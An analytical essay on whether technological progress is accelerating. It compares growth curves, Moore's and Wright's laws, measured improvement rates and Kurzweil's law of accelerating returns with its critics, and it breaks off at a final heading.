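# Is technological progress accelerating, and does that shrink the margin for error?

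## The claim, the curves and the three meanings of "margin for error"

Many writers on technology hold that it improves exponentially or faster. Some also warn that as it improves, the people who build and use it have room for fewer and smaller mistakes. The American historian Henry Adams wrote down both ideas in 1904. They later appeared in mathematics, science fiction and the computer industry, and are now part of arguments about artificial intelligence.

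The claim has two parts. The first is that technological progress is accelerating, which measurements can test. The second is that acceleration shrinks the margin for error, and its truth depends on whether "margin for error" means how well people can predict a technology, how long they have to respond to it, or how bad a failure they can survive. The two parts are separate because a technology can improve fast and stay harmless, or leave no room for a mistake even after it has stopped improving.

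### Five shapes of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its yearly increase divided by its current level. What happens to that rate over time distinguishes five curves that people often confuse:

- **Linear growth** adds the same amount every year. Its growth rate falls, because a fixed addition is a shrinking share of a growing total.
- **Exponential growth** has a constant growth rate.
- **Accelerating growth**, also called superexponential, has a growth rate that itself rises.
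- **Hyperbolic growth** is accelerating growth whose rate rises with the level reached. Its formula goes to infinity at a finite date.
- **Logistic growth**, the S-curve, looks exponential at first. Its growth rate then falls towards zero as the quantity nears a ceiling.

All five curves in the table below start at 100, with an initial growth rate of 5 per cent a year. The accelerating curve's rate then rises by a quarter of a percentage point every year. The hyperbolic curve's rate rises in proportion to its level, reaching 10 per cent at 200 and 20 per cent at 400. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 400.

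| Curve | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 125 | 150 | 175 | 195 | 300 |
| Logistic | 127 | 157 | 190 | 217 | 331 |
| Exponential | 128 | 165 | 212 | 259 | 739 |
| Accelerating | 132 | 187 | 280 | 406 | 5,460 |
| Hyperbolic | 133 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | none (infinite at year 20) |

After five years all the values lie between 125 and 133, and measurement errors of a few per cent would hide which curve produced them. A short series is poor evidence about shape, and the early part of a logistic curve can fit an exponential closely enough to be mistaken for one. Two measurements are even weaker evidence. *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006), a complaint about the loose use of "exponentially", points out that almost any function will run through one small value and a later, larger one.

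### Doubling times, logarithmic charts and the missing knee

An exponential curve has a fixed doubling time. If the level after t years is the starting level times e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718, then the quantity has doubled once e^(rT) = 2. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

A quantity growing at 5 per cent a year doubles every 13.9 years, and one growing at 10 per cent doubles every 6.9. Exponential growth can also be very slow. *Today's Usage Gripe* gives the example of a growth factor of 1.0000001, which, applied once a year, would double a quantity in just under seven million years.

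The doubling time changes on the other curves. The accelerating curve in the table takes 10.9 years to double the first time, 8.0 the second and 6.6 the third. The hyperbolic curve takes 10 years, then 5, then 2.5. Intervals that keep halving like this add up to 20 years, so the quantity would have to double infinitely many times before year 20, which no physical quantity can do. A hyperbolic formula may describe the past well, but it must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity.

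A logarithmic chart makes these differences visible. Equal distances up its vertical axis stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A textbook sidebar, *Exponential growth* (2016), gives the example of a company whose sales start at 1,000 dollars in the first year and double annually, exceeding 2 million dollars by the twelfth. On an ordinary chart, the sales line stays almost flat and then shoots up, while on a logarithmic chart it is straight and its slope is the growth rate. If a line on a logarithmic chart bends upward, growth is accelerating, and if it bends downward, the growth rate is falling, even if the quantity is still rising.

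An exponential curve has no "knee", or moment at which growth takes off, although the upturn on the ordinary chart leads people to look for one. Since e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt), moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same number. Any 20-year stretch therefore has the same shape as any other, and only the figures on the axis differ. *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* cuts one series, with a constant growth factor of 1.5, into such stretches. Growth seems to take off after 1915 on the chart for 1900 to 1920, but the chart for 1920 to 1940 looks flat for a decade and then rises steeply after 1935. People who believe that they live at the turning point of technological history may be right, but an exponential chart can't show it, because the chart would have looked the same to their grandparents.

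### Two senses of "accelerating"

In everyday speech, progress accelerates when each year adds more than the last. In the strict sense, it accelerates only when the proportional growth rate rises, so that doubling times shorten. The exponential curve in the table accelerates only in the everyday sense, because it adds about 5 units in its first year and 13 in its twentieth while growing at a constant 5 per cent a year.

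The two senses can even conflict. *Growth, exponential and otherwise* notes that many people take "exponential" to mean "very fast", and it compares an exponential curve with a quadratic one, which rises with the square of time. A quadratic curve adds more every year while its growth rate falls, so two people with the same data can truthfully say that progress in such a field is accelerating and that it is slowing down. Much of the dispute about technological acceleration is of this kind, and it goes back to the first person who proposed a law of acceleration.

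### Where the idea comes from

Adams wanted to measure social progress as a physicist would, and he chose coal as his measure. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) he estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same ratio to Atlantic steamers, starting with 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving it for each earlier decade. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough for his purposes.

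A ten-year doubling time that holds for sixty years is exponential growth, at about 7 per cent a year, but Adams called it acceleration. He had no figures for earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of 50 or perhaps 25 years for the eighteenth century and remarked that the exact period mattered little. A fall from 50 years to ten would be acceleration in the strict sense, but he assumed that fall rather than measuring it. The ten-year figure also depends partly on his decision to measure power rather than tonnage. He said that each ton of coal yielded three to four times as much power at the end of the period as at the start, which implies that tonnage doubled only every 14 or 15 years.

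Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A "mechanical" phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An "electric" phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and then an "ethereal" phase of about four years would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the end would come in about 2025. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but the formula is arbitrary, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If the 300 years are counted as 3,600 months, the next phase lasts 60 months, or five years instead of about seventeen. Adams left it to physicists to supply a better formula.

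The word "singularity" came into the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for example because its value becomes infinite. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and he gave no curve or date. A literal singularity would require something like hyperbolic growth, because an exponential is finite at every date.

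In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals, which gave later writers a curve based on data. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined that kind of trend with von Neumann's word "singularity". In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* lists this passage as the earliest use of the word in this sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he considered the creation of something smarter than people the essential step.

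Three of the five curves appear in Vinge's argument. He estimated the date from the "amazingly steady" improvement of computer hardware, which is exponential growth. After that date, he expected superhuman machines to design still more intelligent ones in less and less time. That is accelerating growth, although he called it "an exponential runaway". If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, as on a logistic curve, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips.

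Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace a line from Adams through von Neumann and Vinge to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extended the pattern from computer chips to technology as a whole. They argue that disagreement about AI's long-term effects rests largely on non-technical assumptions, including what trajectory technology will follow. This seems right for the far future, since no measurement of past growth settles which curve will continue. For the past, data can show whether a given series bends upward on a logarithmic chart, provided that people agree on what to measure.

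### Three margins for error

Adams's 1904 essay already contains both the curve and the warning. He wrote that if the rates of progress held, bombs would "double in force and number every ten years". He closed with a different worry, that the human mind had so far always reacted to new forces in time but now "would need to jump". The phrase "margin for error" covers both the growing size of the damage and the speed of the required response, which are separate problems. Von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) describes a third margin, the geographical and political room into which an accelerating industry could once expand.

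In current arguments the phrase usually stands for one of three things. A car journey offers an example of each.

- **Forecast error** is the gap between a predicted level or date and what happens. A driver who expects to arrive in 40 minutes and needs 55 has made a forecast error of 15 minutes.
- **Reaction time** is the time between a warning and the point at which a response comes too late. A driver who sees a fallen tree 50 metres ahead will reach it in 3.6 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, and in 1.8 seconds at 100.
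- **Tolerance for failure** is how large, or how probable, a failure can be before the harm is unacceptable or beyond repair. A driver can afford a number of bumps in car parks and not one head-on collision at full speed.

Forecast error, reaction time and tolerance for mistakes can change separately. A better navigation system reduces forecast error without giving a driver more time to brake, and seat belts make a crash more survivable without changing the driver's reaction time. If a technology has doubled every year for decades, engineers may forecast next year's level quite well and still have little time to prepare for it. A nuclear arsenal of constant size involves no growth, yet its owners have little tolerance for an accidental detonation. After the Second World War, von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely, a fear that, as Ulam put it, "proved fortunately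 wrong". He made a forecast error about the date, which had no bearing on how survivable the calamity would have been.

Suppose that a technology becomes dangerous at a certain level and that a warning comes at half that level. Society then has one doubling time to respond. At a constant 5 per cent a year that is 13.9 years, whether the dangerous level is 200 or 2 million, so exponential growth does not shrink this margin. Accelerating growth does: on the accelerating curve in the table, the doubling time falls from 10.9 years for the first doubling to 6.6 for the third. Exponential growth also shrinks the margin if the warning comes a fixed distance below the dangerous level. At the same 5 per cent, the climb from 100 to 200 takes 13.9 years, but the climb from 900 to 1,000 takes only 2.1. The claim that exponential progress leaves less and less time to react therefore depends on warnings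 coming at a fixed distance, an assumption that usually goes unstated.

Tolerance for failure depends less on the shape of the curve. If the worst possible accident grows with the power of a technology, even linear growth will eventually make it larger than a society can survive, and a steeper curve only makes that happen sooner. But if safeguards improve faster than the potential damage grows, the tolerance increases even on the steepest part of the curve.

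## How fast single technologies improve

### Exponential in what?

Technological progress has no natural unit, so the rate of improvement depends on what is measured and how. An engineer can judge a computer by its speed, price, memory, size or power consumption, and these may improve along different curves. Improvement in even one of them can look exponential on an ordinary scale and linear on a logarithmic one, and some familiar scales are already logarithmic.

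The Elo scale for chess players is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many points, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio, the player's odds, by ten. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs used 38 per cent more computing power each year and gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, so exponential growth in computing power went with linear growth in ratings. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 242 points. A gain of 37.6 points a year also raises a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 24 per cent a year, which doubles them every 3.2 years. Progress was therefore linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and neither scale is the correct one.

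Each step takes so much computing because of how a chess program works. If every position allows ten moves, each extra move the program looks ahead takes ten times as much computing. Looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining a million.

Weather forecasters face a similar problem, because their models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes in all three dimensions multiplies the calculation by eight. According to Thompson and colleagues, the computing power of NOAA, the American weather agency, grew by 48.2 per cent a year between 1956 and 2017. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, or about a third of a degree for every tenfold increase in computing power. The error can't keep falling at that rate indefinitely, because it can't go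 below zero.

Any two series that rise over time will correlate, whatever the cause. Thompson and colleagues therefore base their causal claim on engineers' tests, such as NOAA's trials of whether a forecast improves when the calculation runs longer. These tests seem to be good evidence that more computing power improves results, but weaker evidence of how much. In the paper's chess data, computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. Yet the paper also cites a finding that a modern program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Programmers were clearly improving the software as computing power grew, so the 88 per cent probably includes some of the effect of their work.

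Most researchers avoid the problem of scale by tracking a physical quantity, such as calculations per second, or the cost of one unit of a product. A doubling then has a definite meaning, but the chess and weather records show that it may bring much less than twice the benefit.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore at first expected the number of components on a chip to double every year, but in 1975 he changed this to every two years. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (Shiltsev, 2011) fitted an exponential to transistor counts from 1971 to 2009 and found a doubling time of 1.9 years. Chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep up that pace. Economists and engineers now also use "Moore's law" for the more general claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year.

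An older rule, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, rather than to time. Under Wright's law, every doubling of that number cuts the cost by the same percentage, perhaps because people learn by making things.

The two laws give identical results when production grows exponentially. Suppose that cost follows Moore's law, C = C₀e^(−mt), and that cumulative production is x = x₀e^(gt). Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting this into the first gives

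C = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, because doubling x always multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−m/g). If each doubling cuts cost by 20 per cent and production doubles every three years, cost falls by 7.2 per cent a year. Nobody could then tell from the cost curve which law produced it.

The two laws give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If production starts to double every two years, the yearly fall in cost rises to 10.6 per cent under Wright's law but stays at 7.2 per cent under Moore's. If yearly output levels off, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer than the last, so progress slows under Wright's law. Under that law, faster growth in demand would therefore speed up a technology's progress, while a saturated market would slow it.

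In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including aluminium, beer, transistors and solar panels, using data series of 10 to 39 years. For each year in a series, they fitted each law to the earlier data only and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. They also found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which explains why the two laws performed so similarly and means the data could hardly separate them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

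*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War that attributed about half the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to the passage of time. On that evidence, both laws are partly right, and a technology's rate of improvement depends partly on how much of it people buy.

### Steady rates, but very unequal ones

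Nagy and colleagues found that exponential improvement is common, contrary to Bill Gates's remark that it is rare and that information technology had spoiled people. Beer production and offshore gas pipelines improve along the same kind of curve as computers, only more slowly. A constant rate describes most technologies fairly well over a few decades, though the curves are noisy. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat 53 of them as random walks around an exponential.

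Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put measured rates of improvement at between 3 and 65 per cent a year and suggest two reasons for the spread. First, the parts of some products interact so strongly that changing one forces changes to others, while designers of more modular products can improve one part at a time. Machines that carry power tend to be tightly coupled, with side effects such as waste heat and corrosion that engineers must also deal with. Second, performance responds much more strongly to a change of size in some technologies than in others.

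The few technologies with a long record of measured performance account for less than 15 per cent of American patents, so Singh and colleagues estimated how fast the rest improve. They sorted more than five million patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technologies, which cover 97 per cent of the patents they considered. For each technology, they calculated how central its patents are in the network of citations between patents. Among 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement, those with more central patents improve faster, with a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the rate. They used this relationship to estimate a rate for every technology.

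The estimated improvement rates average 19 per cent a year, but more than 60 per cent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, and 83 per cent by less than 25 per cent. Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies, or 11 per cent, improve faster than integrated chips, while 134 improve by less than 5 per cent a year. The table gives some of the rates from Singh and colleagues, with the corresponding doubling times.

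| Technology | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical hair and wrinkle removal | 1.9% | 36 years |
| Candles | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 10 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 8 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5 years |
| Integrated chips | 36.5% | 23 months |
| Online commerce systems | 122.8% | 7 months |
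| Network management software | 228.8% | 4 months |

The bottom rows are the least reliable. Hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods, and the two estimates are far above the 65 per cent that Basnet and Magee give as the top of the measured range. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures. If the number of patents in a technology is a fair measure of effort, effort explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in rates.

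The survey cannot show whether improvement in any technology sped up or slowed down, because its method assigns each technology one constant rate for the whole period.

### When the rate itself rises

Researchers need longer series to see whether rates change. In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published a set that covers storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it. They measured each task by performance and by performance per dollar. The storage records run from punch cards to optical discs, and the calculation records from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Koh and Magee fitted a constant growth rate to each of the six series.

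*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalyzes the same data, which in five of the six cases begin in the nineteenth century. It uses a formula that includes the exponential as a special case but also allows doubling times to shrink or lengthen. In all six series the doubling times shrank, which is acceleration in the strict sense, and the statistical tests rejected a constant rate.

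It is less clear how the acceleration happened. A hyperbola and a pair of exponentials with a single break between them both fit the data well, and the researchers could not rule out either. If the hyperbola is right, progress would still be speeding up today, whereas the exponentials imply that it sped up once and has since kept a constant pace. The economist William Nordhaus, who compiled his own long series of computing speeds, found a major break around the Second World War, when engineers began to replace mechanical calculators with electronic ones. Nagy and colleagues did not interpret their own breakpoints as technological revolutions, and they considered the dates at which their hyperbolas reach infinity far too uncertain to be useful.

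Very long series also compare unlike things. *The Progress of Computing* describes the tabulating machine that Herman Hollerith entered in a government test in 1889. It processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, faster than any rival, but it could only count the people in given categories. Anyone who plots it on the same trend line as a programmable computer has to decide how many calculations each card counts as.

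The finding is consistent with the constant rates that Nagy and colleagues reported two years later for 62 technologies, because a slowly shrinking doubling time looks constant over 10 to 39 years. They concluded that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over short spans.

The longest series of this kind covers infantry weapons from about 1200 to the present. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) assembled data on more than 120 bows, crossbows, muskets and rifles. No single property of these weapons improved regularly. A longbow of 1180 could shoot five arrows a minute, while a Brown Bess musket of 1722 could fire only three shots. The musket ball left the barrel with about 3,350 joules of energy, roughly twice as much as a bullet from an M27 assault rifle of 2008.

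The researchers combined muzzle velocity, effective range, projectile mass and rate of fire into one measure, using a computer to find the weights that made it follow a smooth curve over time. Their preferred curve is superexponential, with a doubling time that falls from about 61 years in 1500 to 23 years in 2000.

This is weak evidence of acceleration. Kott and colleagues searched for a measure that would behave regularly, so its regularity is partly a result of that search, and the weights change with the curve they assume. A plain exponential fits almost as well as their preferred smooth curve, explaining 94.2 per cent of the variation against 95.5 per cent. They set the exponential aside partly because it gave rate of fire almost no weight, which they found implausible for guns. That is a reasonable military judgement, but it means they did not choose the curve on the data alone. Here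 too, two exponentials with a break, in this case in 1832, fit slightly better than the smooth curve, but Kott and colleagues preferred the smooth curve because it was simpler and had smaller forecasting errors.

### Technologies that level off

Aircraft were among the first machines to have their progress charted systematically. The US Air Force charted it in the early 1950s to help decide which planes to fund, according to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. Aircraft speeds were rising fast at the time. The jet airliners that entered service later that decade cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour, and today's airliners fly no faster. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor. Manufacturers kept improving fuel consumption and cost, so airliners have improved for decades when measured by fuel burned per passenger, but not when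 measured by speed.

Parts of computing have slowed too. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes how processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept rising because manufacturers put several processors on one chip. Growth in the capacity of DRAM, the main memory of computers, slowed in stages. For twenty years manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a memory chip every three years, a doubling time of 18 months. From 1998 the doubling time was two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. Hard disks had been getting cheaper exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat for some time.

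Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. Blok's *Trends in Computing (2011)* tracked the prices of individual computer components from the 1990s. When he later extended the data to 2021, he saw a dramatic slowdown in improvement.

The Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago, went through the whole logistic pattern in ten years. A collider's performance is measured by its luminosity, which determines how many collisions it produces per second. The Tevatron's luminosity doubled about every six months from 2001 to the middle of 2002, then every 17 months until 2007, and after that the doubling time was six years. Shiltsev attributes this pattern to the timing of improvements. Engineers made about thirty, each raising luminosity by an average of 14 per cent, which together multiplied it by about 50. Growth stayed exponential while the improvements came at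 regular intervals, and slowed once the engineers had used up their ideas for that machine.

Singh and colleagues object that such plateaus usually belong to one product or one company, while the technology as a whole keeps improving. They cite Clayton Christensen, who found that components in his data levelled off only for particular firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that an apparent plateau in the equipment for printing circuits on chips did not last. The objection holds for the Tevatron, since a new machine at CERN in Geneva replaced it as the world's highest-energy collider, but not for airliner speed, where no successor has arrived in more than sixty years. A new design can end a plateau, but people may not find one, and customers may not want it.

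### From single technologies to technology as a whole

The technologies people chart are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find that had at least ten unbroken years of both price and production data and measured the same kind of unit throughout. A product that failed early, or changed into something else, would not qualify. Koh and Magee's series contain only record performances, which by definition never get worse. The patent survey covers the widest range of technologies, and only one in nine of them improves faster than the chip, the usual example of exponential progress.

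Unequal rates also make overall progress harder to assess, because the result depends on how one combines the technologies. Suppose two technologies start at the same level, and one improves at a constant 5 per cent a year and the other at a constant 40 per cent. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine them.

| Way of combining the two | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate after ten years |
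|---|---|---|
| Average performance | 22.5% | 39.0% |
| Average of the logarithms of performance | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Cost of buying one unit of each | −22.5% | −6.0% |

Average performance accelerates because the faster-improving technology soon makes up nearly all of the total. The cost of buying both falls more and more slowly because the faster-improving one soon costs so little that nearly all the spending goes to the slower one. The average of the logarithms changes at a constant pace. The first row is more relevant to someone who cares about the most powerful machine in existence, and the last row to a household that needs both medicine and computing.

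Even if many separate fields improve at steady exponential rates, technology as a whole could therefore be speeding up, advancing at a constant rate or slowing down. Anyone who claims that it is accelerating has to say which technologies count and how much weight each gets, or show that progress in one makes the others improve faster.

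## Kurzweil's argument that progress as a whole accelerates

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that technologies do make one another improve faster. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He put it forward in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and explained it in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The argument has four parts:

1. Each technology follows an S-curve. It improves exponentially until its method has no more to give.
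2. When a technology nears its ceiling, people switch to a different one, which starts an S-curve of its own.
3. Each stage supplies better tools for building the next, so the next step takes less time.
4. The sequence as a whole therefore grows exponentially. As it pays off, people invest more in it, and the growth rate rises too.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have applied the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises continuously, the total is about 14,800. A bigger problem is that nobody has defined "a year of progress" in a way that makes it countable.

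If the yearly amount of progress doubles every decade, the total grows exponentially. Progress then accelerates in the everyday sense, but its growth rate stays constant. Kurzweil uses "accelerating" to mean "exponentially growing". He also makes the stronger claim that the growth rate itself rises, which he bases mainly on computers.

### Five kinds of computer

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by their speed per 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation. They belong to five kinds: the electromechanical calculators of the early American censuses, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, transistor computers and computers built from integrated circuits. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to a critic on the website Edge, he explains that engineers turned to transistors because they could not make vacuum tubes any smaller and still keep the vacuum inside them.

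On a logarithmic chart, the 49 machines formed a line that bent upward, which means the growth rate itself was rising. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil's later chart, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), has a different shape. It plots the best value for money in computing from 1939 to 2023, and he describes the line as roughly straight. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "absolutely straight". The growth rate would then be constant. The endpoints he gives imply about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 19 months. He also writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which means a doubling about every 16 months. That is a little faster than the long-run average but slower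 than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines would have given a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same period, about 20 times the gain he reports.

The starting dates may explain part of the difference. A chart that begins in 1939 would largely miss the jump in the growth rate that came with electronic computers around the Second World War. But Kurzweil says the later trend goes back at least to the 1880s, which is hard to reconcile with the slower doubling he once reported for the years before 1950. His more recent evidence supports fast exponential growth in computing but gives little support to a growth rate that keeps rising.

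### What better tools can explain

The essay includes a small mathematical model of the feedback. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = bV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = abW, so W = W₀e^(abt)

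This is exponential growth at the constant rate ab. In this model, better tools keep progress going but do not make it accelerate in the strict sense.

Kurzweil gets a rising growth rate by adding spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows at the rate abN. If spending doubles every decade, a growth rate of 5 per cent becomes 10 per cent after ten years and 20 per cent after twenty. The formula he prints for this case mistakenly simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling every decade. Spending can't outgrow the economy for ever. If it doubled every decade while the economy grew at 3 per cent a year, it would go from 1 per cent of the economy to all of it in about 116 years.

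Even the constant growth rate depends on how strong the feedback is. Kurzweil's model is the case p = 1 of the more general dW/dt = cW^p. If W starts at 100 and grows at an initial 5 per cent a year, then with p = ½ it reaches 400 after 40 years, a little over half its value with p = 1, and its growth rate has halved. With p = 2, growth is hyperbolic. Better tools help to build still better ones in all three cases.

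In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil describes how the feedback works in practice. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next design. This is good evidence that the feedback exists, but it gives no information about the value of p.

### Does a successor always arrive?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubted that one could generalize from such charts. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a run of unlucky Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier did not believe that forecast either, but he thought the method was much the same as Kurzweil's. He also imagined dinosaurs extrapolating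 from their own growth to predict that their descendants would be able to touch the moon.

Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more machines, and that no calculator from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. This answers the charge that he picked convenient machines, but Lanier also asked about the choice of technology. Computing has moved from one kind of hardware to the next four times. If each successor had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, one technology in sixteen would still get through four such changes, and anyone looking back for examples of unbroken progress would find it.

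Passenger aircraft are an obvious counterexample, since they fly no faster than they did in the late 1950s. Kurzweil accepts that transport is "resting at the top of an S-curve", but says there is little pressure for a successor because communication now replaces much travel. Video calls have surely replaced some business trips, but airlines carry far more passengers than they did in 2001, so people still want to travel. And if the lack of a successor always shows that people didn't need one, no stalled technology could count as evidence against his law.

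The next change in computing hardware is also later than Kurzweil expected. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to become the sixth kind of hardware. In 2024 he still described the transistor's replacement as a future event. Computing kept getting cheaper anyway, which is encouraging for anyone who extrapolates the trend, but it also means that the trend did not depend on a new kind of hardware arriving when he expected.

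In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann offers another explanation for the steady pace. He points out that chipmakers adopted Moore's law as their road map and spent vast sums on meeting it, so the law was partly a plan. Kurzweil has a good answer. In *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, he said that the growth had gone on for forty years before anyone noticed it. Nobody could have been planning for it during those years, so planning may help explain the regularity of the later decades, but not that of the earlier ones.

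### Transport, energy and medicine

Kurzweil gives the law a different scope in different texts. The 2001 essay applies it to all of technology. In the reply to Lanier, he wrote that "specifically the processing and movement of information" grows exponentially, and the 2024 book also refers to information technologies. In the Bessemer interview, however, he extended the pattern to "every field". The narrow version is easier to defend, but it supports few conclusions about progress as a whole unless cheaper computing speeds up everything else.

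Trends in energy partly support Kurzweil's argument. On Science Friday, he said that solar cells had become 99.7 per cent cheaper since 1975. At that rate, the price halved about every six years, which is impressive but roughly four times slower than in computing. He added that energy from solar and wind power was doubling every four years and would meet all needs in about ten years. The doubling rate measures how much equipment people install, which depends on subsidies and demand as well as on the quality of the technology. Solar and wind's share of the energy supply also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot keep growing exponentially.

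Kurzweil's favourite medical example is Moderna's Covid vaccine. By his account, the company designed it with computers in two days and released it after ten months. That was remarkably fast, but even designing it instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the total time. Releasing it much sooner would have required speeding up other work, such as testing and manufacturing.

Nordmann gives similar examples. Chips that analyse a drop of blood can make many more measurements than older methods, but doctors already have more data than they can use, and turning the rest into diagnoses would require advances in physiology and pathology. Brain-computer interfaces, which let people control a computer with brain signals, went from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts predicted that they would match the speed of speech by 2020. Extending the exponential from those two measurements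 would give 1.4 million bits a minute by then. Nordmann objects that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, a limit that faster computers would not remove. In 2024 Kurzweil still named bandwidth as the biggest obstacle to connecting brains to computers.

Nordmann also denies that technology is changing life faster than before. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent over those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had. A reader replied with a long list of inventions from Nordmann's lifetime, including personal computers, satellite navigation and magnetic resonance imaging.

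Lists like these can't settle the matter, because nobody agrees how much each invention counts. The mortality figure is firmer, but equal percentage cuts save fewer lives as mortality falls. If 100 children in every 1,000 die, cutting the number by 80 per cent saves 80 of them, and cutting it by another 80 per cent saves only 16. Medicine could therefore advance at a constant exponential rate while each generation noticed a smaller change.

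Lanier also argued that bigger and faster computers do not mean that computer science improves exponentially. He complained that programs responded to a keystroke more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil answered that users always want more functions, which use up the extra speed. This is a fair defence of programmers, but it also means the benefit people get from computers does not follow the curve on Kurzweil's chart.

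### Exponential or S-curve?

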